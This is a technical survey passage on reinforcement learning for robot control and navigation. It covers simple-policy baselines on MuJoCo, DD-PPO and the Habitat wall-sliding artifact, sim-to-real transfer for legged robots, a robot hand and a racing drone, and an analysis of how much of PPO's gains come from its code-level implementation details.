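A few months before the PPO paper, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, had asked whether the MuJoCo tasks needed neural networks at all. Their simplest policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. For Hopper, which has 11 observations and 3 torques, this takes 36 numbers, compared with 5,123 in a network of the size that Schulman and colleagues used. A slightly richer policy first passes the observations through a fixed set of random sine functions and takes the weighted sum of the results. The team trained both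 with the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, and compared their final scores with published scores for networks trained with TRPO:

| Task | Linear | Random sine functions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 361 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,590 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 6,477 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,631 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,297 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,237 | 6,482 |

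The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer, but reached 79 to 94% of the network's score on the other tasks. The sine functions beat the network on three tasks, or on five if the policy always applies its mean torque instead of drawing one at random. On Humanoid, staying upright could account for about 5,000 points of every score.

Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy and dropped the policy gradient too. Their method adds random numbers δ to all the weights M at once, runs one episode with the altered policy, and runs another with the same numbers subtracted. It then moves the weights towards whichever version earned more. Repeating this for several random directions gives the update

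$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the total rewards of the two episodes, σ_R is the standard deviation of these rewards, α is the step size and b is the number of directions kept, those that produced the highest rewards. The method also rescales the observations so that none dominates because of its units. It doesn't use a critic or estimate which individual actions were good.

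After a million steps, random search scored 361 on Swimmer, 3,047 on Hopper and 2,345 on HalfCheetah, beating PPO on all three. On Walker2d it scored 894, about a quarter of PPO's score. The comparison somewhat favours random search, because Mania and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each task on the same three seeds they used to report results, whereas PPO used the same settings for every task. When they then ran random search with 100 new seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on the other tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

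Random search also needed a change to the reward. Four of the six tasks give a bonus for every step without a fall, which led the method to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for testing. The best linear policies for Humanoid then averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time, although on some seeds the figure hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

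In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) tested a controller that uses no observations. Each joint follows a sine wave regardless of what the body is doing, and an optimiser tunes about a dozen parameters, such as the height and timing of the waves. Across five MuJoCo tasks and ten seeds, this controller performed about as well as PPO after a million steps. It cannot react to a push, but its performance suggests that walking forward on flat ground in these simulations mostly requires finding a good rhythm.

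### Which tasks still separate the methods

With enough training, the methods differ most on HalfCheetah. After 10 million steps, SAC, an off-policy actor-critic method, scored about 11,500 there, while random search scored 5,024. SAC also beat random search on Ant, by about 2,500 to 2,072, but lost to it on Hopper. On Walker2d, random search reached 4,205 after 5 million steps, against SAC's 3,500. Random search's poor early score on Walker2d therefore reflects slow learning rather than a limit of linear policies. Raffin and colleagues found that SAC did better than their sine waves on most tasks, with Swimmer the exception. Following earlier work, they also raised the discount factor to 0.9999 for Swimmer, so the poor scores of deep methods on that task in 2017 may have come from the discount factor rather than the networks.

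A harder version of a task can also reveal differences between the policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues noticed that a walker trained on the standard task walks well from its usual upright start but falls after a small push and cannot get up. Standard episodes start close to upright and end at the first fall, so the policy never learns what to do in other positions. In their version, some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward but walked less efficiently. A policy with 500 sine functions did best, ahead of the neural network.

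The benchmark results therefore provide little evidence about whether deep networks are necessary for control, as Rajeswaran and colleagues also concluded. Neither they nor Mania and colleagues tested their simple policies on courses like those of Heess and colleagues, where the policy has to adapt its steps to the terrain ahead.

### Finding the way through unseen buildings

A linear policy is much less promising for navigation by camera, because the agent has to work out the layout of a room from thousands of pixels. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained PPO agents for this task in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. The agent starts at a random place in a building it has never seen, without a map, and receives a target such as "5 metres north, 10 metres east". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it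 succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

The standard score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also accounts for the length of the route. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, capped at 1. SPL is the average over all episodes. An agent that takes 12 metres to reach a target 10 metres away scores 0.83 for that episode. To get an SPL of 1, the agent would have to take the shortest route every time, without a map.

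The agent had a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, and a simulated "GPS+Compass" sensor that gave its exact position and heading relative to the start. Its policy combined a large convolutional network with a memory of earlier steps. During training it received a reward for getting closer to the target, a small penalty at every step, and a final bonus proportional to its SPL.

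Rendering buildings is slow, so Wijmans and colleagues spread PPO over many graphics chips. Each chip runs four environments and computes a gradient from up to 128 steps in each. The chips then average their gradients, so every copy of the policy stays identical. Large buildings take longer to simulate, so to limit delays, once 60% of the chips have finished collecting data, the others stop early and use what they have. With 256 chips, the system gathered experience 196 times as fast as with one.

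This allowed 2.5 billion steps of training in under three days on 64 chips. A person taking one step per second would need about 80 years to take as many. The amount of training matters because, in earlier comparisons, conventional methods that build a map and plan a route had beaten learned agents trained for 5 million steps but lost to agents trained for 75 million.

The best agent succeeded in 99.7% of validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.969, and in 98.0% of episodes on a separate test set, with an SPL of 0.948. An agent with an ordinary colour camera instead of a depth camera succeeded in 99.1% of validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.929. To test how much vision contributed, the team trained a blind agent that had only the position sensor. It managed short trips, which mostly require turning towards the target and walking straight, but on trips of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was 0.3, against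 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera.

The position sensor was essential. With a colour camera but no position sensor, the SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### Sliding along walls

The simulator also made the task easier than it looks. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that agents in Habitat slid along walls they walked into, as characters do in many video games, and learned to use this to cut corners. A real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something. The simulator measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even when the agent had slid around a corner, so some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route. DD-PPO's scores come from the 2019 Habitat challenge, which allowed sliding.

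To test how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot, Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents with DD-PPO and ran them on a wheeled robot in a laboratory room and in a scanned copy of that room. They used three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, and the real runs took 40.5 hours. Under the challenge settings, eight of the nine agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, so simulated scores were almost useless for predicting which agents would do better on the robot.

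The team then searched for simulator settings that predicted the real results better. The best ones had sliding switched off and no random error in the agent's movements:

| Measure | Challenge settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of simulated and real success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of simulated and real SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

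These improvements are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the settings from 22 combinations using the same nine agents and the same room as in its reported results. But switching off sliding clearly matters. In a wider set of scanned buildings, the depth agent trained with sliding dropped from an SPL of 0.66 to 0.35 when the team turned sliding off, while an agent trained without sliding dropped only from 0.68 to 0.59.

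In Kadian and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the three agents trained with sliding ranked in the middle of those tested, with average SPLs of 0.58 to 0.64, while the best agent, trained without sliding, reached 0.74. These results are less severe than their statement that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in reality. The stronger finding is that the simulated scores were useless for choosing between agents.

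The sliding setting continued to distort results for years. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph. Some recent work had reported that a small network could learn this from reward alone. Monaci and colleagues trained such an agent with PPO for 500 million steps. It succeeded in 83.6% of episodes with sliding, but only 31.7% when they trained and tested it without sliding. The success rate fell much less, from 90.5% to 81.7%, for an agent whose vision network had first learned to judge the relative position of two views.

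Sliding still helped in training. The small agent trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when tested without it, and in 65.7% after another 100 million steps of training without it, twice the rate of the agent that had never been able to slide. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that cannot slide early in training keeps getting stuck and seldom sees the goal, so its vision network learns little.

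### Navigation since DD-PPO

The other unrealistic feature was the perfect position sensor. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.3% when they lost the sensor and faced realistic camera and movement errors. The missing sensor accounts for almost all of the drop, since *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) found 99.8% success with the same kinds of error and a perfect sensor. Both teams added visual odometry, which estimates the agent's movement by comparing successive images. Zhao and colleagues' version raised the best success rate on the Habitat benchmark from 64.5% to 71.7%.

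To find a kind of object, such as a chair, a robot must recognise objects as well as navigate. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) tested this in six homes. A policy trained end to end to map images to actions fell from 77% success in simulation to 23% on the robot, while a system with separately learned parts rose from 81% to 90%. Larger models and more varied training have since made the end-to-end approach much stronger. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent with a colour camera by on-policy reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of steps. The agent found its object in 85.5% of episodes on the Chores-S benchmark, 28.5 percentage points above the previous best, and also worked on real robots without further training.

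PPO has become a routine tool for navigation on modest hardware. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) used it to train every agent in its urban benchmark, and training took 8 hours on one GPU for clear routes and 24 hours for routes with moving obstacles. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that learned to follow pavements with PPO in simulated streets. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) builds its simulator from ordinary videos of people walking. Its PPO agent collided with a pedestrian in 3.7% of test episodes, and pretraining the agent to imitate the camera's movements gave no benefit over training from scratch.

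However, training from scratch no longer gives the best results at reaching a target position. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026), an agent trained only by reinforcement learning reached about 55% of its targets in a newer set of scanned buildings. NavDP, which generates candidate paths with a diffusion model and selects one, reached 71%, and the paper's own method reached 78%. These figures cannot be compared with DD-PPO's because the buildings and the rules of movement differ.

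Reinforcement learning can still improve such a model after its initial training. *X-NavDP* (2026) applies it to a diffusion policy and reports 84% success across 40 indoor scenes and three types of robot, against 61% for NavDP. The gain depends on the method. An earlier attempt to improve NavDP with reinforcement learning raised its success with a wheeled robot in homes only from 68.1% to 68.7%, while X-NavDP reached 88.7% in the same setting. Large models are also learning navigation from examples instead of trial and error. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes 984,000 training samples for reaching a target position, all generated in Habitat.

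## How well do policies trained in simulation work on real robots?

Simulator errors may only make a wheeled navigation robot less efficient, but they can make a walking robot fall or a racing drone crash. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with idealised motors that deliver any requested torque instantly. With this policy, the real robot could not take a single step without falling.

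Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap. Training on the robot itself would avoid it, but typically takes weeks or months of operation, and the robot may move erratically while it learns. Most projects therefore combine two approaches: making the simulator more accurate and training the policy to tolerate an inaccurate one.

### The usual recipe

Most projects follow roughly the same steps:

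1. Build a simulation of the robot and write a reward for the task.
2. Train a policy in many parallel copies of the simulation, usually with PPO, while varying the physics and the sensor readings.
3. Run the policy on the real robot.
4. Correct the simulation where the robot behaved differently, and train again.

The cycle repeats until the policy is reliable, as Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe it.

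In the first step, a reward that comes only with complete success gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add terms that reward partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*, trained a child-sized humanoid called BRUCE to walk at a commanded velocity, with a main reward of

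$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the command is 1 metre per second and σ is 0.5, the reward is 1 at the right speed, 0.61 at half that speed and 0.14 for standing still, so any small improvement increases it. Other reward terms penalise tilting, large torques, sudden changes of command and slipping feet.

The variation in the second step is called domain randomization. BRUCE's simulator varied the robot's mass by up to 20%, delayed its commands by up to 40 milliseconds, added bumps of up to 2 centimetres to the ground and kicked the robot about once a second. A policy that walks under all these conditions cannot depend on the exact value of any of them. Ranges that are too narrow leave the policy unprepared for the real robot, while ranges that are too wide make the task hard to learn.

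Domain randomization can be used with algorithms other than PPO. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, on 18 simulated tasks with five levels of randomization, then tested the policies under altered physics. Randomization could help all three algorithms, but its effect varied by task, and no algorithm consistently benefited more than the others. They tested only in simulation, so the results may not carry over to real robots.

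Policies usually leave the lowest level of control to a classical controller. ANYmal's policy outputs a target position for each of its 12 joints, and a controller in the motor unit turns it into torque. A common form of such a controller acts like a damped spring:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. If the stiffness k_p is 50 and a motionless joint is 0.1 radians short of its target, the torque is 5 newton-metres.

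### OpenAI's robot hand

Handling an object is a hard test for policies trained in simulation because they have to control the object as well as the robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. A standard solving program chose the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

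The policy chose one of 11 changes in position for each of the hand's 20 powered joints. It treated the joints separately, so it needed 220 outputs instead of one for each of the 11^20 combinations. The reward was the reduction in distance to the current goal, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the cube. PPO's critic received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which is possible because the robot doesn't need the critic after training. The policy received only noisy estimates like those it would get on the real robot.

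The team could not measure the friction and elasticity of a Rubik's cube accurately, so it relied on randomization and let an algorithm choose the ranges. In automatic domain randomization, each property of the simulation has a lower and an upper limit that start at the same calibrated value. The algorithm periodically sets one property to one of its limits, draws the rest from their ranges and records how many goals the policy reaches. If the average number of goals is high enough, that limit moves outward, and if it is too low, the limit moves inward. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

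The policy trained for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then ran each policy ten times on the real hand. In every trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply the same scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, which is as difficult as solving the cube. The "half" column counts trials that completed at least 22 of these 43 moves, including about 15 quarter turns.

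| Randomization and training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, most randomization | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

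OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles. Both figures depend on a cube with built-in sensors, and with cameras alone the hand never completed the full sequence. The 20% figure comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. However, the hardest scrambles are close to the worst case, because almost every position of the cube takes fewer than 26 quarter turns to solve.

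In a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, simulated scores were a poor guide to performance on the robot. A policy trained with hand-set randomization averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation but 2.7 on the robot. One trained for the same time with automatic randomization averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. An older policy had averaged 18.8 on the robot, but averaged 4.0 after the team changed its hardware and simulator.

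Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that the policy, which has a memory, adapts to the particular cube and hand during a trial. In 10,000 simulated trials, the average time per flip fell by 1.6 seconds from the first flip, levelling off at about 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory partway through a trial slowed the next flips. The real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, which is consistent with this adaptation.

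### Walking on ANYmal

For ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues instead made the simulator more accurate. The robot's motors drive its joints through springs. The team spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of these motors and springs, but the robot also fell at once when it ran policies trained with that model. They replaced the model with a small neural network that predicts each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. Less than four minutes of data were enough to train the network, because the robot's 12 identical motors supplied more than a million samples. They also trained the policies on 30 simulated versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions.

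This work used TRPO instead of PPO, and each training run took at most eleven hours on a desktop computer. Over the same random commands, the learned policy had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second and used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 0.231 metres per second and 97 watts for the best existing controller for ANYmal, which was hand-designed. A second policy raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. A third learned to get up after a fall and succeeded from all nine starting positions tested, including one almost upside down. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the team fitted springs three times stiffer.

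That robot had no information about the ground ahead. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a terrain map built from depth sensors. The map can be badly wrong because snow can leave it empty, tall grass can look solid, and a shiny floor can appear as a trench. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy with perfect information about the simulated terrain. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher's actions from joint measurements and noisy, incomplete maps. The student learned to use the map when it agreed with the joint measurements and to rely on those measurements when it did not.

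The new controller reliably climbed wooden steps 30.5 centimetres high, while an earlier one that walked only by feel began to fail at 20 centimetres. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. The robot then completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in Switzerland in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. It did not fall, and stopped only for a battery change and a loose shoe. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a later version that switches between several learned skills and climbs onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

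### The Swift racing drone

Drone-racing policies can be compared directly with human pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies through a course of gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and a classical filter combines them with the motion sensors' estimate of the drone's position. A small policy network trained with PPO then outputs the total thrust and the rate of turn about each axis, the same commands that human pilots send. A standard flight controller converts these commands into motor signals.

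The main term of the reward is progress towards the next gate:

$$r^{\text{progress}}_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where d is the distance to the gate's centre and λ a constant. Flying away costs as much as flying closer earns, so circling gains nothing, while faster flight passes more gates in the fixed length of an episode. Other terms reward pointing the camera at the next gate, which improves the position estimate, and penalise jerky commands and crashes.

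A first policy trained for 50 minutes in simulation. The team then flew it on the real course for about 50 seconds, with an external motion-capture system recording the drone's true position, and compared the recording with the simulation. The errors were of two kinds:

- **Perception.** At high speed the camera image blurs and the position estimate drifts, differently on each flight. The team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible patterns of drift from a few examples.
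- **Dynamics.** The drone accelerated differently from the simulated one, but in a largely repeatable way. For each simulated situation, the program looked up the five most similar moments in the recording and added their average error.

Swift's policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Unlike most such projects, this one did not randomise the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic noise or aerodynamics, neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a conventional controller following a precomputed path could finish a lap. Swift finished in every setting.

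In three-lap races against human champions, all of whom had a week to practise on the course, Swift won 15 of 25:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

If Swift and the human pilots were equally good, Swift would still do at least this well about one time in five, so its wins alone do not prove that it was better. Its times are stronger evidence, since it set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human, and its lap times varied less. Swift had the advantages of sensing its own acceleration and reacting in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took 30 images a second while theirs took 120.

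Swift lost ten races, four from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying more slowly. The policy has no information about the other drone, so it cannot avoid its opponent or slow down to protect a lead. Swift was also never trained to carry on after a crash, whereas human pilots can do so if their drone still flies. Its gate detector learned from images of this course, so a change in lighting or surroundings can make the system fail.

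### Comparison with optimal control

Before learned policies, engineers usually planned a path with a mathematical model of the drone and then had a controller follow it. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two such optimal-control methods with a reinforcement-learning policy on the same course. Trajectory tracking follows a precomputed fastest trajectory, with a set time for reaching each point. Contouring control follows a path but adjusts its timing in flight. Both methods repeatedly plan a short way ahead, which is known as model predictive control. The cells give the average lap time and the success rate:

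| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator used for design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned trajectory was fastest under ideal conditions, but it used all the motors' power and left none for correcting errors. Optimal control can be reliable if it gives up some speed. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with reduced thrust completed every real flight at an average of 6.12 seconds a lap, and a hand-tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds.

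Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning won because it searches better or because it has a better objective. They trained a policy on the objective that optimal control uses, which is to follow the precomputed trajectory. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than model predictive control did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. With the same learning algorithm and no domain randomization, a policy rewarded for progress through the gates passed every gate. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from its objective. The progress reward let the policy choose a safer line through the gates, while the tracking policy had to return to a plan that might no longer be possible. Classical optimal control cannot optimise the progress objective directly, because that objective lacks the mathematical structure these methods need.

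The policy also beat the three champions in time trials, but it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system, which neither the pilots nor Swift had in their races. That may be why the policy transferred to the real drone without correction from real flights, while Swift needed noise models.

Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021) found in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a PPO policy trained on random courses could adapt to moved gates during flight, whereas computing a fastest trajectory takes hours. But the policy lacks the performance guarantees of trajectory optimisation. Tanaka and colleagues report that a learned policy for the legged robot BRUCE handled different surfaces better than a model predictive controller did.

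### Humanoids

Humanoids are harder to control than four-legged robots because they have more joints and fall more easily. One common approach is motion tracking, in which the policy receives a recording of a person's movements, adapted to the robot's body, and earns reward for matching it. Seo and colleagues used it to make a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, lift boxes and perform a dance lasting more than two minutes. They trained the policies with a faster off-policy alternative to PPO, while randomising friction, mass and balance and pushing the simulated robot.

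*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual Gaussian policy with a flow policy. PPO usually draws each joint's command from its own Gaussian distribution, so its random exploration cannot coordinate several joints. A flow policy turns random numbers into an action over several small steps, which allows it to vary the joints together. However, PPO needs the probability of each action to compute its ratio, and calculating that probability for a flow policy takes a lot of computation.

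Yi and colleagues replace it with the flow model's training error, which tends to be lower for actions the model is more likely to produce:

$$\hat{\rho} = \exp(\ell_{\text{old}} - \ell_{\text{new}})$$

If an update lowers the error on an action from 1.0 to 0.9, the estimated ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.11. PPO then clips this estimate. For actions with a negative advantage, the method uses a penalty like the one in *Simple Policy Optimization*, which pulls the ratio back towards 1 once it has moved too far. Policies trained this way walked on a Booster T1 humanoid and tracked six recordings of dancing, running, fighting and other movements on a G1, averaging about two and a half minutes. The robots followed a recording or a commanded velocity, so the results show good balance and coordination but don't show that the robots can decide what to do.

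### The cost of each new robot and task

A new task usually needs a new reward. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms for things like posture, joint angles and foot placement, each with its own weight. Seo and colleagues argue that this makes tuning difficult and training fragile. They used fewer than ten terms for walking. Nearly the same set worked on two humanoids and with three algorithms, including PPO, so some of the complexity is avoidable. They still needed different settings for different tasks, with a discount factor of 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for tracking movements.

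Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that a knowledgeable person needs about two days to design the cost function and starting positions for an ANYmal walking policy. The getting-up policy took about a week, mostly because it was hard to write a formula that kept the robot from swinging its legs too fast or landing on fragile parts. They say designing a controller by hand takes months for each manoeuvre. A trained network also tends to do only one thing. Hwangbo and colleagues trained separate networks for walking, running and getting up, and Yi and colleagues trained one for each recorded movement.

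Results are weaker for tasks that involve handling objects. OpenAI's robot hand was far less reliable at manipulating a Rubik's cube than ANYmal was at walking. Walking also depends on contact, but the ground usually stays still, whereas a cube slips, sticks and changes shape in the hand.

### Learning from demonstrations

Many robots that handle objects instead use a network trained on human demonstrations to predict the action a person took in each situation. This approach needs no simulator or reward, but someone has to supply the correct actions. Reinforcement learning can find movements that nobody has demonstrated, such as ANYmal's way of rolling back onto its feet.

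Demonstrations and rewards can also be combined. Yi and colleagues trained flow policies on demonstrations of five simulated handling tasks, using camera images, then improved them with rewards and reached high success rates on all five. On a task involving a can, the starting policy succeeded only about 10% of the time when it sampled its actions at random. The new method still improved it, while two variants of an earlier fine-tuning method often failed from that starting point.

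Demonstrations help most when rewards are rare, because the policy reaches some of them from the beginning. Without demonstrations, small choices in the algorithm can determine whether the policy learns at all. Yi and colleagues trained an object-lifting policy with rare rewards, starting from an untrained action network. It succeeded 73% of the time with standard PPO clipping and 7% of the time with the penalty that had helped their robots walk, probably because the penalty kept the policy too close to its random starting behaviour.

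## Which parts of these algorithms produce their gains?

PPO beat TRPO on most of the simulated robots in 2017, and its clipped objective got the credit. But OpenAI's PPO code contained other changes that the PPO paper hardly mentioned or left out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) called these changes code-level optimizations and measured how much of PPO's lead came from them.

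### Nine changes in the code

They counted nine such changes in the standard OpenAI implementation:

1. Value clipping limits how far the critic's estimates can usefully move in one round.
2. Reward scaling divides each reward by a running measure of how much the returns vary.
3. Orthogonal initialisation picks the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning-rate annealing makes the gradient steps smaller as training goes on.
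5. Reward clipping cuts off scaled rewards beyond a limit, usually 5 or 10 in either direction.
6. Observation normalisation shifts and rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts off normalised inputs, usually at 10 in either direction.
8. Tanh activations squeeze each hidden unit's output into the range from −1 to 1.
9. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

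Value clipping copies the idea of the clipped policy objective. The critic's loss becomes the larger of two squared errors:

$$L^V = \max\Big[(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_{\text{new}},\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose the old estimate is 4.0, the target is 5.0 and ε is 0.2. When the new estimate reaches 4.6, its squared error is 0.16, but the clipped estimate of 4.2 has a squared error of 0.64. The loss is the larger of the two, 0.64, and stays there if the estimate rises a little further, so the gradient is zero and the critic stops learning from this sample. A limit of 0.2 would be far too tight for returns in the hundreds, so value clipping only makes sense together with reward scaling.

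Reward scaling keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 3 becomes 0.06 in training. The critic's targets then have a similar size on every task, so the same learning rate can be used for all of them. DQN's reward clipping has the same purpose, but scaling preserves the difference between large and small rewards.

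The initialisation matters most in the policy's last layer, where OpenAI's code makes the weights very small. As a result, the untrained policy draws its torques from nearly the same distribution, centred on zero, whatever it observes. On the MuJoCo tasks, the code also anneals the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the run.

### PPO against TRPO, with and without them

Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute for a full ablation of only the first four implementation details. They trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with all 16 combinations of these details, using five seeds for each and the best learning rate they could find. Reward scaling, annealing and initialisation each made a marked difference, and the highest scores needed all three. Value clipping gave no clear benefit.

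They then separated the algorithm from its code. They stripped the optimizations from PPO, added them to TRPO, and also built a version of PPO that had optimizations but no clipping. Each score is an average over at least 80 agents:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the optimizations | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the optimizations | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
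| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with optimizations, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Ordinary PPO beat ordinary TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the optimizations, PPO scored 56 points below ordinary TRPO on Walker2d, 99 above it on Hopper and 88 above it on Humanoid. PPO's update rule therefore explains none of the gap on Walker2d, about a fifth on Hopper and two fifths on Humanoid. The optimizations raised PPO's scores by 17 to 20% on all three tasks. They raised TRPO's by 9% on Walker2d, 21% on Hopper and 76% on Humanoid, where TRPO with the optimizations beat ordinary PPO.

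The Humanoid result is less impressive than it looks. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good code-level settings for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI's repository, so TRPO was tuned more carefully. All the Humanoid scores are also low, because none of the agents learned to stay upright for long. The simulated humanoid earns about 5 points for each step it stays upright, so a score of 1,030 corresponds to roughly 200 steps of a possible 1,000.

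The main finding holds despite both objections. On Walker2d and Hopper, where the policies had learned to move, the optimizations still mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO.

### PPO without clipping

PPO without clipping beat PPO without optimizations on every task. Compared with full PPO, the version without clipping scored 13% lower on Walker2d, 6% lower on Hopper and 3% higher on Humanoid. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2017 ablation, in which PPO with no limit on its updates did worse than a random policy.

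The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. The search by Engstrom and colleagues gave the unclipped version a policy learning rate one-fifth to one-eighth of full PPO's. Small steps keep the new policy close to the old one even without clipping. Clipping may therefore be most useful as protection against a learning rate that is too high.

Clipping only partly protects against large policy changes. Engstrom and colleagues recorded the probability ratios while training on Humanoid, and the largest were consistently above the limit of 1 + ε. They trace this to the first gradient step of each round, when every ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, not on ε.

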